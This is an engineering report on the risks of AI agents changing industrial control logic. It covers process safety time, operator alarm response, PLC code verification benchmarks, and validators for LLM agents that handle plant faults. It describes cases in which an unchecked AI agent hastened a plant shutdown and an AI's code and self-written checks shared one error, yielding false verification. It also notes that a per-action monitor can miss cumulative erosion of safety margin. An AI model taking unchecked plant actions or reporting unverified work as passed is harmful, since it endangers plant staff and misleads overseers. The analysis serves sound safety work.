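A check that compares each action only with the plant's current state can miss small losses of safety margin that add up over several actions. One check in the study rejects an action if a simulation predicts that the plant will cross a protective limit, or that the action will use up more than a fifth of the normal safety margin compared with doing nothing. In principle, five successive actions that each use up 19% of the normal margin could all pass and leave the plant with 5% of it. A limit on the total change since the last human review would catch this, though someone would have to decide when to reset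 the total.

### A model that no longer fits the process

An AI's model of the process can also become less accurate without any edit to the logic. CISA and its partners call this model drift. It happens when the AI receives data unlike its training data, often because the production process has changed.

Suppose an AI sets a tank's inlet valve from forecasts of demand, and the level controller corrects any forecast errors. In the AI's model, the inlet delivers 1 litre a second for each per cent of valve opening. This is true at first, but a filter slowly clogs until the inlet delivers only 0.8. When users draw 50 litres a second, the AI opens the valve to 50%, the level controller adds 12.5 points, and the level holds steady. But the model still predicts a maximum inflow of 100 litres a second, and the pipe can now deliver only 80. If the AI relies on this prediction and schedules a draw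 of 90 litres a second, the level falls by 2.5 millimetres a second and the low alarm sounds in a little over five minutes.

The usual remedy is retraining, and the agencies recommend updating models regularly with new plant data. But if engineers use the same data to teach a monitor what is normal, the monitor will treat a valve opening of 62.5% as ordinary for a draw of 50 litres a second, hiding the evidence of the clogged filter. Someone therefore has to ask why the data changed before using it for training.

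### When the fault is fast

If an AI's edit drives the inlet valve fully open, anyone looking at the screen can see the level climbing, but the tank can overflow in 80 seconds, so more time would help. With the creeping drain valve, operators have more than three weeks, but the level shows no sign of the fault. More time would help there only if someone also watched the valve.

How quickly a fault stops the plant depends on the process and on what has failed. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, a faulty pressure sensor stopped the plant after 187.5 minutes and a failed pump after 6.9 minutes. An AI's response can also shorten the time. When a drum in the plant leaked, an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 when no agent intervened.

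A recent accident caused by human error shows how little time a fast fault can leave. On 4 June 2025, at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, someone opened valves by mistake, and flammable gas flowed backwards into a furnace and exploded. The explosion came six minutes after the mistake, according to *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a post on the small news blog Bureaucracy Times. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026), citing the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, gives Shell's estimate of the damage as $95 million.

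### Stuxnet and Triton

The best-known cases of altered control logic are deliberate attacks. One of them, Stuxnet, was malicious software that changed the logic of PLCs running uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The version that altered the centrifuges' speed was spreading by June 2009, so the altered logic may have run for up to a year before a Belarusian antivirus company discovered the software in June 2010. The company found it because a customer's Windows computers in Iran kept restarting. Over the following months, analysts worked out that the software also altered PLCs.

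In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders put their own code into safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A controller tripped in June, and staff treated it as an equipment fault. In August several more tripped after an internal check failed, and investigators then found the code. Exactly how long the altered code ran is not publicly known, but about two months passed between the first trip and the discovery.

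In both cases, people discovered the altered logic through a side effect, not by routinely comparing the running program with an approved copy. The attackers were trying to stay hidden, so these lags may be longer than those for an AI's mistake. But a mistake may not cause a side effect such as a computer crash or a failed internal check.

### Accidents caused by AI changes

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an AI system's own change to control logic causing harm or a near miss at a working plant. In the closest reports, people used AI to attack PLCs. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes security researchers who accidentally destroyed hardware while using Claude to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*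 (2026) describes hackers who deliberately misused AI, using scripts it had written against Siemens PLCs.

The lack of known cases suggests that AI changes have not yet caused a disaster too big to go unreported. It is much weaker evidence that they are safe, partly because few plants let an AI act on its own. The IEEE Computer Society describes the move towards autonomous control as slow, with most industrial deployments still at an early stage. Bad changes that staff catch in time may also go unreported.

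Investigators may also fail to recognise such a case. If the tank ran dry because an AI had rewritten the drain logic, plant staff might well record a valve fault. To find the real cause, investigators would have to compare the old and new programs and then establish that an AI wrote the new one, which the log may not show.

If no failures occur in $N$ years of operation, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ a year, at 95% confidence. The lowest dangerous failure rate HSE accepts for an ordinary control system is one in about eleven years. Showing that AI-controlled loops match that rate would take about 34 years of combined operation without a dangerous failure. The AI controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili have run for roughly six years between them. The calculation also assumes that the logic stays the same, which would not hold if the controllers were retrained.

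## How much time there is between a fault and harm

The small water tank had a process safety time of 80 seconds, measured from the failure to the overflow. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, defines the term the same way, but many engineers also use it for shorter intervals that start at the alarm or the trip. Distinguishing these intervals is useful when AI modifies control logic, because a change can shorten one without affecting another.

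### Where the clock starts

EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, publishes a widely used guide to alarms. EEMUA's glossary entry, *Process Safety Time*, measures this time from the failure, as the standard does. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the standard's definition but calculates from the moment the process reaches its alarm limit. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) starts later still, at the safety system's trip point, because the time of the original failure "may be indeterminate".

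Faults in control logic often have that problem. For the creeping drain valve, the time to harm starts as soon as the AI's edit takes effect, but for the code that mishandles a failed level transmitter, it starts only when the transmitter fails, perhaps a year later.

There is also a practical reason to start counting late. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) calls the standard's figure "not particularly useful" by itself for design, since a safety system can't respond until its sensor reading reaches the trip point. But the time before the alarm can sometimes be used. A monitor that watches the valves could detect a wrongly closed one at once, while a level alarm can't sound until the tank has filled to the alarm level.

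### A tank with 15 minutes to spare

The tank in this example is larger than the earlier one, with a floor area of 10 square metres. The level is normally 2.0 metres, the alarm sounds at 2.6, the safety system trips at 3.0 and the tank overflows at 3.5. Water flows in from the plant upstream at 1 cubic metre a minute and flows out at the same rate. When a fault closes the outlet valve, the level rises by 10 centimetres a minute, so the alarm sounds after 6 minutes and the safety system trips after 10. If nothing stops the inflow, the tank overflows after 15 minutes.

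The process safety time is 15 minutes by the standard's definition, but 9 minutes if counted from the alarm and 5 if counted from the trip. If a designer writes down "15 minutes" and a colleague counts it from the alarm, the colleague will plan on 6 minutes that the operator doesn't have.

For the time after the alarm, Akintoye and Harrow use the estimate

$$t = \frac{x_{\text{haz}} - x_{\text{alarm}}}{r}$$

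where $x_{\text{haz}}$ is the value at which the hazard occurs, $x_{\text{alarm}}$ is the alarm limit and $r$ is the rate of change. For the tank, this is $(3.5 - 2.6)/0.1 = 9$ minutes.

Suppose an AI raises production by doubling the flow through the tank to 2 cubic metres a minute. Inflow and outflow still match, so the level stays at 2.0 metres and the screen looks normal. But if the outlet valve closes, the level rises twice as fast and the tank overflows after 7.5 minutes. The time from alarm to overflow has fallen from 9 minutes to 4.5, even though the AI didn't change any alarm limits.

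Other changes shift the times differently. The table lists the times in minutes. Those in the first three columns are measured from when the outlet valve closes.

| Change made by the AI | Alarm | Trip | Overflow | From alarm to overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Flow doubled | 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Normal level raised from 2.0 to 2.4 m | 2 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Alarm limit raised from 2.6 to 2.9 m | 9 | 10 | 15 | 6 |

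Raising the normal level shortens the process safety time, as the standard defines it, by 4 minutes, but the operator still has 9 minutes after the alarm. Raising the alarm limit shortens the operator's time by 3 minutes but leaves the process safety time at 15 minutes. A plant that recalculates only one of these intervals will therefore miss some harmful changes.

Plants may not recalculate either of these times. In Akintoye and Harrow's method, engineers work them out during design and record them in the project's instrument database. After the AI doubled the flow, the entry for this tank would still read 9 minutes.

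### Fitting the response into the time

A response works only if all its steps together take less than the time available:

$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{process}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

The last term on the left is the time the process takes to stop getting worse once the equipment has moved. It is close to zero for the tank, where the level stops rising when the inlet valve shuts. A hot reactor may keep heating for some time after its cooling returns.

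Suppose the tank's operator needs 4 minutes to work out what has happened, the inlet valve takes another minute to close, and the sensing delay is negligible. This 5-minute response leaves 4 of the original 9 minutes to spare, but doubling the flow cuts the available time to 4.5 minutes, which is too short. To avoid an overflow, the level can rise by at most 0.9 metres in those 5 minutes, or 0.18 metres a minute, which corresponds to a flow of 1.8 cubic metres a minute. Above that flow, the plant can't count on the operator to respond in time. An AI agent that answered alarms in the operator's place would also have to decide early enough for the valve to close before the tank overflowed.

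The automatic trip handles the doubled flow much better. In a January 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, IEC 61511 committee member Ed Marszal said the firm usually starts by requiring a safety function to act within 10 seconds, allowing 1 second each for the sensor and the logic and 8 for the valve. His rule of thumb is that a valve closes at about one inch of diameter per second, so a 30-inch valve needs around 30 seconds. Even a valve that large would shut well within the two and a half minutes between trip and overflow.

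Marszal argues that the standard uses the wrong comparison when it requires a safety function to act within the process safety time. In his example, a reactor's cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing briefly, then the reactor slowly warms past its normal range and eventually reaches the trip temperature. The sensor sits inside a thermowell, a protective metal tube that also has to heat up. Minutes may pass before the safety system can detect anything, so equipment chosen to respond within the full process safety time could close the valve after the explosion.

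Marszal said the committee therefore planned to use a new term in that requirement, "maximum equipment response time", meaning the time from when the sensor itself reaches the trip point to the hazardous event. The older term, "process safety time", would remain elsewhere in the standard because so many people use it. He hoped the revision would come out in 2026. The IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) issued in February still contained the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment, and there is no sign of a newer edition since. An engineer who follows the wording of the standard therefore still works with the process safety time.

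The thermowell's delay matters more when an AI change makes the process faster. Suppose a vessel takes 80 seconds to heat from its trip temperature to its limit, and the sensor reading lags by 20 seconds. The equipment then has 60 seconds to act. If the vessel heats twice as fast, it reaches the limit in 40 seconds, but the lag is still 20 seconds, so the equipment has only 20 seconds to act, a third of the original time.

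### How thin the margin can be

Gould's case study in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* describes a new steam system at a large British refinery. The system sprays water into hot steam to cool it before it enters older pipes with a design temperature of 280°C. If the spray fails, a safety function has to shut a valve before the pipe wall gets that hot.

According to the simulations in PTQ, a total loss of spray water would bring the steam to its 400°C trip point in 3 minutes 47 seconds and the pipe wall to its limit in 5 minutes 6 seconds. That leaves 1 minute 19 seconds for the safety function. If only the high-pressure spray fails, the steam heats more slowly and the pipe wall takes 6 minutes 56 seconds to reach its limit. The remaining spray can cool the steam if the control system increases it, and recovering from an unnecessary shutdown could take several shifts. The designers therefore added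 a second trip at 280°C that waits 5 minutes before it acts. After that delay, the safety function still has 1 minute 12 seconds.

In PTQ, Gould estimates that the function needs between 15 and 60 seconds, mostly for the thermowell to warm up and an 18-inch valve to close. At 60 seconds, it would have 12 of the available 72 seconds to spare. Dearden cites a common rule of thumb that a safety function should need less than half the time available, which here would be 36 seconds. Marszal considers the rule unnecessary as long as the function is faster than the hazard. Dearden is concerned about ageing, since valves stick and sensors become fouled. He suggests allowing for response time to grow by 2% a year, even for sensors and valves on clean duty. Over ten years, this would increase 60 seconds to about 72, leaving no margin. The 60 seconds is a rough upper estimate, and Gould notes that the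 designers could choose a shorter delay if a detailed calculation required it.

The refinery's design uses most of the time between a fault and harm to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, which is reasonable as long as the process behaves as the designers simulated it. If an AI later made the steam heat up faster, that time would shrink, and the plant would have little to spare.

The case also shows that the simple estimate, which assumes a constant heating rate, can be wrong. When only the high-pressure spray fails, the steam heats from 230°C to 280°C in 44 seconds. At that rate it would reach 400°C less than two minutes later, but in the simulation it levels off at 393°C. The estimate is too pessimistic for this failure. For a runaway reaction, which speeds up as it gets hotter, an estimate based on an early rate would overestimate the time available.

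In their simulations, the designers also assumed that the control system would not help and that the valve for the remaining spray would stay where it was. This is cautious for a conventional controller that either responds correctly or does nothing, but a faulty AI might close the valve. The 400°C trip would then act, but the pipe wall would already be warmer than in the simulation of a total failure, so the safety function could have less than 1 minute 19 seconds.

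### Alarms too late for an operator

Akintoye and Harrow, engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler, tested whether operators would have enough time to respond to alarms at a planned para-xylene plant. They studied a distillation column and the equipment around it. For each failure, they first made the constant-rate estimate, using the equipment's design limit as the hazard value because the exact point at which a vessel gives way is uncertain. They then modelled the column, its pipes and its shut-off valves in the process simulator Aspen HYSYS Dynamics. Once the model was steady, they introduced the failure and timed how long the process took to go from the alarm limit to the design limit.

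| Failure | Quantity | Normal | Alarm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve on the column's overhead line shuts | Column pressure (bar above atmospheric, or barg) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Refrigerant stops reaching a condenser | Gas temperature at the compressor outlet (°C) | 62 | 80 | 120 |
| Feed stops and the level control valve opens fully | Liquid at the bottom of the column (% of volume) | 33 | 20 | 5 |

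In all three cases, the time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow cite from EEMUA's 2007 guide as the minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that the alarms were "demonstrably not effective" as independent layers of protection. A time under 20 minutes means the column pressure rose by more than 0.22 bar a minute on average.

An earlier alarm would help with the liquid level but would make little difference for the column pressure. The pressure alarm is already only 0.3 bar above normal. Setting it at the normal pressure, where it would sound constantly, would give the operator only about 7% more time at a steady rate of rise, so the plant needs an automatic trip or a slower process. For the liquid level, an alarm close to the normal 33% would give almost twice as much time as one at 20%.

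The study covers one design and three failures, and its times come from a simulator. The result should still worry anyone who relies on operators to catch an AI's mistakes, because the column's alarms came too late even with ordinary control logic.

### How long operators need

The 20-to-30-minute figure comes from the 2007 edition of EEMUA's guide, which has since been revised twice. The current edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has a section on operator response times, but EEMUA doesn't make the text freely available. A plant should check the recommendation in that edition before designing around the old one.

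The figure is the time a plant should give operators to respond. They may use much less of it, so the figure does not imply that they are slow. EEMUA's glossary entry *Operator Response Time* defines this time as running from the alarm to the moment when action is required. Akintoye and Harrow divide the operators' task into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it.

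Measured times are much shorter, but they come from a simpler task. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), a Louisiana State University thesis, tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators who ran a simulated liquid pipeline for an hour at a time while alarms arrived at different rates. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that the operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. They had no other work during the test, whereas operators in a real control room also make phone calls, keep records and adjust the process.

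A fault in AI-written logic probably takes longer to understand than most simulated alarms, because the operator may not know what the AI changed or why, and has to consider that the controller itself may be wrong. If the operator phones to ask whether to stop the AI, as staff at Yokkaichi did, a 5-minute call is too long for the tank with the doubled flow, even if the person at the other end knows the answer.

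Some plant owners want to credit their operators with more than the usual tenfold risk reduction. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the regulator's guidance to its inspectors, treats an alarm credited with more than this as a safety instrumented system that includes the operator. An AI that halves the time an operator has to respond to such an alarm is therefore changing a safety system, even if it has no access to the safety controller.

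### Alarm floods

Operators have even less time for each alarm during an alarm flood, when many alarms arrive at once. According to Chemical Processing, EEMUA's 1999 guidelines described fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset as manageable and more than 20 as "hard to cope with". The researchers in Louisiana found that students handled up to ten alarms in ten minutes without slowing down but took longer per alarm at 20. At that higher rate, experienced operators were about twice as fast as the students. Buddaraju found that the operators' response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes.

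At 30 alarms in ten minutes, one arrives every 20 seconds. An operator who needs 26 seconds for each can deal with about 23 of them, so 7 are still waiting after ten minutes. If the operator takes alarms in order, the next one waits about 3 minutes. If that alarm is for the tank with the doubled flow, which overflows 4.5 minutes after its alarm, the operator would have a minute and a half to find the cause and close the valve.

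Alarm rates this high do occur. Chemical Processing cites a study for HSE in which the average monthly peak was between 31 and 50 alarms per ten minutes at 95% of the operator consoles. Peaks on ships can be higher. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports a peak of 4,691 alarms in ten minutes. It also reports that crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or bypassed the alarm circuits.

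An AI could cause a flood of alarms more easily than a single broken valve could, because it can change settings on many loops at once. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) reports an experiment in which people looked for relevant alarms among irrelevant ones. How well they detected the relevant alarms depended on how fast alarms arrived, but not on the share that were relevant, which ranged from 2% to 10%. Filtering out irrelevant alarms may therefore help mainly by reducing the rate at which alarms arrive.

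The operators in Louisiana coped by answering high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as before and letting low-priority ones wait, so the tank's alarm would probably not wait 3 minutes if it had a high priority. But Akintoye and Harrow set priorities partly from the calculated process safety time. If engineers ranked an alarm when it left the operator 9 minutes, it keeps that rank after the AI has cut the time to 4.5 minutes, and the operator may leave it waiting.

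## Checking a change before it reaches the plant

Once a faulty change is running, operators and safety devices have to act within the process safety time. A check before the change takes effect avoids most of this time pressure. New program code can stay on a test computer for days while the old program runs the plant. There is much less time to check an AI's response to a fault, such as a new setpoint, because the process may already be moving towards a limit.

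### Three checks for program code

The simplest check is to compile the program. The compiler rejects misspelled names, a number where the program needs an on/off value, and calls to blocks that don't exist. It has no information about what the program is for, so a line that fully opens the water tank's inlet valve when the level transmitter fails compiles just as well as one that holds the valve still. The Fraunhofer assistant automatically checks only that the code compiles, so the engineer has to catch any other errors.

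Model checking is a mathematical search for a way to break a stated rule, called a property. For the tank, one property might be that the outlet pump is never on while the level reading is below 0.5 metres. The model checker works through every state the program can reach, for every combination of inputs, and either confirms the property or returns a sequence of inputs that violates it. It can find a mistake in a branch that runs once a year, such as when a transmitter fails, without waiting for the failure to happen.

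The main difficulty with model checking is the number of states. A program with $n$ on/off values can have up to $2^n$ states, so 40 such values allow about a trillion, and timers and measured quantities add many more. A model checker may therefore run out of time. It also checks only the properties that someone has written down, and it often has no model of the plant, so it treats any input as possible at any moment.

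Closed-loop simulation runs the program against a model of the plant. The program's outputs move simulated valves and motors, and the simulated equipment's response determines the next inputs. For the tank, the simulation would show the level swinging up and down if a gain were too high, a fault that a compiler can't detect. But a simulation covers only the situations that someone chooses to run, so the faulty line never runs unless one of them includes a failed transmitter.

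According to *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), adding a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker raised the success rate of AI-written PLC code from 47% to 72%, though more than a quarter of the attempts still failed.

### How often accepted programs fail

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., October 2026) tests what AI-written programs do to a simulated machine. Its 100 tasks draw on patterns in 2,201 files from industrial automation projects. An easy task might have a gripper pick up one product, while a hard one might have two separate jobs share a shuttle. Each task comes with several operating conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs.

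The simulator scores task success and safety violations separately. A program can complete its task while violating an interlock, or fail harmlessly by leaving the equipment idle.

Six language models each wrote three programs per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, which involve one function, and 84.09% of medium cases, which combine several functions of one job. It succeeded in only 24.51% of hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment. The hard tasks are also much bigger, with an average of 128 input and output signals in motion control, compared with 9 for the easy ones, so shared equipment is not the only reason for the drop.

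Before each simulation, a check confirmed that the program had the right format, used supported instructions and declared the right inputs and outputs. GPT-5.5's programs passed in 1,393 of 1,419 cases. In 37.33% of the cases that passed, the program then failed its task, broke a safety rule or did both. It broke a safety rule in 231 cases, about one in six, and still completed the task in 16 of those.

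This upstream check is weaker than a compiler, so the 37.33% doesn't show how much a compiler would miss. Kim and colleagues also tested four published workflows that check and revise AI-written code, each with GPT-5.5. In two of them, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC, the language model can use a compiler's error messages to repair its program. Of the cases where the final program compiled, 44% with LLM4PLC and 40% with AutoPLC still ended in a task failure or a safety violation.

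The results for model checking are harder to interpret. Agents4PLC, another of the workflows, translates the finished code into a model and checks it against properties that an AI has derived from the task description. It confirmed the properties for only 11 of the 100 tasks. The programs for those tasks succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rule. For 69 tasks, the model checker reached its two-minute limit, and the programs succeeded in 148 of 354 cases and broke a safety rule in 85. Verification may explain little of this difference, since simple programs are easier both to write and to verify.

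A plant could let the model checker run overnight, but more time doesn't always help. LLM4PLC applies its model checker to the AI's plan for the program, and 63 of these checks timed out. When Kim and colleagues reran them with a limit of five minutes, 61 timed out again. (LLM4PLC also shows why it matters what a tool has verified. A correct plan doesn't guarantee that the code follows it.)

Timers are another obstacle. In tests reported in *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties for 32 programs that contained a common type of timer, mostly because it didn't support the code or couldn't translate it. Control logic uses timers for delayed trips, alarm delays and many start-up steps, so this gap affects the parts that most need checking.

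Overall, the four workflows in PLCWorld succeeded in 53% to 63% of cases, compared with 61% when GPT-5.5 wrote each program once. None of the workflows used the simulated plant to find and repair mistakes, though doing so might have helped more.

PLCWorld's machines exist only in software, and Kim and colleagues haven't compared them with measurements from real equipment. The simulator leaves out contact forces, so a part can't slip out of a gripper that holds it too loosely. The tasks involve moving machines and workpieces, not chemical processes. The GPT-5.5 figures of 84%, 25% and 37% come from single attempts without tools or feedback, and stronger models were available by December 2026, so an engineer using a current assistant should get better programs. Slow programs alone don't explain the failures, because doubling the final deadline changed each model's success rate by less than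 1.5 percentage points.

### A gripper that lifts too early

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. In one of their tasks, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to grip the product. A program that waits 0.15 seconds would work if the gripper took 0.12 seconds, but if it took 0.18, the lift would rise and leave the product behind.

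The program compiles, and its commands come in the right order. A model checker would confirm that the lift never starts before the command to close the gripper. But the program wrongly assumes that the gripper has closed once it sends the command. A correct program would wait for the sensor to detect that the gripper is holding something. The models' instructions even included the warning that "an output command is not proof that its physical action has finished".

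The tank's start-up sequence could go wrong in the same way. The inlet valve can fill the empty tank to 1.5 metres in 60 seconds, so an AI might start the outlet pump after 60 seconds instead of waiting for the level reading. If a clogged filter cut the flow by a fifth, the pump would start at 1.2 metres. If the inlet valve had stuck shut, only the low-level interlock would keep the pump from running dry.

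A single simulation could miss this error, because the program works whenever the equipment is fast enough. PLCWorld can find it by running the same program under several conditions. For a real plant, someone would have to know how slow each valve and gripper can get, and then test the program at those speeds.

### When the check repeats the mistake

One Agents4PLC program had to put a workpiece down on a receiver. Input X22 turns on once the receiver has the workpiece, but the AI took it to mean that the receiver was ready, so its code waited for X22 before opening the gripper. The AI-written properties contained the same misreading and required X22 to be on before the gripper opened, so the model checker confirmed that the code satisfied them.

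In the simulation, the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions, because it could open only after X22 turned on, and X22 couldn't turn on until the gripper opened. The model checker had no plant model, so it treated X22 as an input that could turn on at any time.

Agents4PLC derives its properties from the task description without using the code. That separation didn't help here, because the same language model generated both the code and the properties from the same description.

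This program did no damage, but the same kind of mistake could be dangerous. Suppose the tank has a switch that turns on when the level falls below 0.5 metres, and the AI assumes that "on" means there is enough water. Its code would run the pump only when the tank was nearly empty, and the code would still satisfy a property based on the same assumption. A person who knows what the switch means should therefore write the properties, or at least read them.

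People also get properties wrong. Tu and colleagues report that PLC engineers audited 117 test tasks that originally came with Agents4PLC and found defects in the reference checks for 43. Later corrections removed wrong constants, contradictions and tautologies. A tautology is true of any program, so it makes a faulty program look verified.

### SemaPLC's verification gate

Tu and colleagues, many of whom work at appliance maker Midea and robot maker KUKA, designed SemaPLC to control when an AI may call its work finished. The AI first compares its code with the requirement, using a checklist that engineers wrote. SemaPLC then compiles the code inside the existing project and runs a test copy, forcing inputs to chosen values and recording the outputs.

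In SemaPLC, ordinary software decides whether the program has passed. Every pass the AI reports must match an entry in the log, and any edit cancels all earlier passes. The AI gets at most two repair attempts for each check, and editing the program doesn't reset the count. The delivered file must be identical to the one that last compiled. If the AI runs out of attempts, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete.

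Even a small edit should cancel every earlier pass, because small edits can have wide effects. Suppose an AI raises the tank controller's gain because the level recovers too slowly in the last test. The new gain might cause the overshoot that an earlier test had ruled out. If the earlier pass still counted, the new gain would reach the plant without being tested for overshoot.

In an example from a coking refinery, the test run exposed an error that compilation had missed. The program had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the transmitter fault taking priority. SemaPLC's first version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases, which showed up when the test forced a low flow. The AI corrected the line, and SemaPLC compiled and tested the program again.

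To measure what each check contributed, Tu and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65 tasks and compared the outputs of the programs it wrote with those of hidden reference programs. The average score out of 100 rose from 23.1 with no checks to 30.3 with the checklist, 43.7 when compiling was added and 54.1 with all three checks. The number of tokens (units of text) the model processed rose almost fourfold. With all three checks, wrong values still made up 24.4% of outcomes, and more than two thirds of those came from tests in which an input was beyond its normal limit, which is when a plant most depends on its alarms and interlocks.

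The gate guarantees that the recorded checks belong to the delivered program, but not that they were good enough. In PLCWorld, programs that had passed SemaPLC's checks succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases and broke a safety rule in 81. The AI works out the expected test results from the written requirement, so if it misreads the requirement, the code and the tests can both be wrong, as in the X22 case.

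KUKA has built SemaPLC into its engineering software, and development time on the company's internal projects reportedly fell by 45% on average. Tu and colleagues still leave final acceptance to tests at the plant and engineer-led commissioning.

### Checking an action while the plant runs

A supervisory agent that responds to a fault can't wait for an overnight test. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, describe a faster procedure, which they published in June 2026:

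1. Monitoring software detects a fault and identifies it.
2. A language model chooses an operating state that the plant can safely move to. A second agent, also a language model, works out the pump, valve or setpoint changes.
3. A simulator applies these changes to a copy of the plant with the same fault.
4. A validator compares the result with the interlocks, the operating envelope and limits on recovery time and valve movement.
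5. If the validator rejects the proposal, the AI receives the reason and tries again. Once it has used up its attempts, a fallback takes over.

The validator relies mainly on fixed rules and calculations, so a persuasive explanation from the AI shouldn't affect the verdict.

The step after the validator's final rejection is easy to get wrong. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an earlier version of the idea on a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing plant. In the paper's description, a safety system takes over when the AI runs out of attempts. But the published algorithm sends the AI's current action to the simulated plant, even though the validator has rejected it, and labels this step "fallback". On a real plant, the validator would then delay a rejected action without blocking it. A reviewer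 therefore has to read the code that runs after the last rejection as well as the diagram.

### Rules or simulation

The validator can use rules, a simulation or both. Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks at 60% while users draw 50 litres a second. The level rises by 2.5 millimetres a second and will reach the high alarm in 200 seconds. The AI proposes to lower the level setpoint from 2.0 to 1.5 metres.

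A rule-based validator checks that the level controller exists, that the AI may change its setpoint and that 1.5 metres is within the allowed range. All three are true, so it accepts the proposal unless someone has written a rule about stuck valves. A simulation-based validator runs the change on a model with the stuck valve. The simulated level keeps rising, so the validator rejects the change. If the AI then proposes to open the drain far enough to release 10 litres a second, the simulated level stays constant and the validator can accept the proposal.

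Rule-based checks take almost no time, so the AI can have many attempts (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, 2026). They suit choices between a few fixed routes, such as switching from a main pump to a bypass pump. Setpoint changes need simulations, which take longer and so allow fewer attempts. The tutorial recommends telling the AI exactly which limit it broke and by how much, because it then finds an acceptable answer in fewer attempts than if it is only told that its change was rejected.

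Rules can also cover matters that a simulation can't. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes checks on an AI's evidence, authority and procedure, followed by a check on the physical consequences. An AI may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling and still propose something it has no authority to do, or base its proposal on a suspect flow reading. Failing any one check rules out the proposal. Asking a person to verify a reading counts as a valid response. Misra and colleagues stress that passing the checks does not certify a proposal as safe.

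A second language model can also check changes, and it needs neither rules nor a simulator. Vyas and Mercangöz compared this approach with other validators on their simulated chemical plant, using 20 fault scenarios. Without an AI agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, acting unchecked, the plant stopped in 13. Rule-based checks reduced this to 7, but when a second call to the same model reviewed each proposal, the plant stopped in 15. The difference between 13 and 15 could be chance, but the result gives no reason to trust a weak model to check itself.

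With three other language models, the plant stopped in 5 to 8 scenarios when a validator checked the proposals. In four scenarios involving a loss of cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could have kept the plant running, and a validator can only reject bad actions, not generate good ones.

The tutorial advises against using a language model for this job if existing rules already cover the faults, if only a few faults are possible, or if the plant has to respond within milliseconds.

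### Results for a mixing plant and a reactor

Vyas and colleagues tested their procedure on two simulated plants with two small, inexpensive OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The mixing plant fills three tanks and empties them one after another into a fourth. The AI has to choose the route and switch on the right pumps and valves. The reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat, and the AI has to choose setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded for each fault.

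| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing | Clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck almost shut | 10 | 4 |

For the mixing plant, Vyas and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60. The five faults account for only 50 runs per model, so the totals probably include ten runs without a fault. Without those ten, GPT-4o-mini's total is 41 of 50. Runs averaged about 33 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 seconds with GPT-4o-mini.

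In the mixing plant, GPT-4o-mini switched on every pump and valve it needed, but it also switched on equipment that should have stayed off. When the main pump was weak, the planning step correctly chose the bypass route, but the next step often started the main pump as well. For this fault, 71 of the 184 activations ordered were wrong. With the faulty sensor, the model chose the bypass although the main route still worked.

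Rule-based checks are good at catching an extra pump because each route has a short list of permitted equipment. Getting the AI to correct itself was harder. GPT-4o-mini recovered in 44% of the weakened-pump runs that needed a correction and 33% of the faulty-sensor runs that needed one. Vyas and colleagues conclude that retries can fix occasional slips but not a persistent misunderstanding of the fault.

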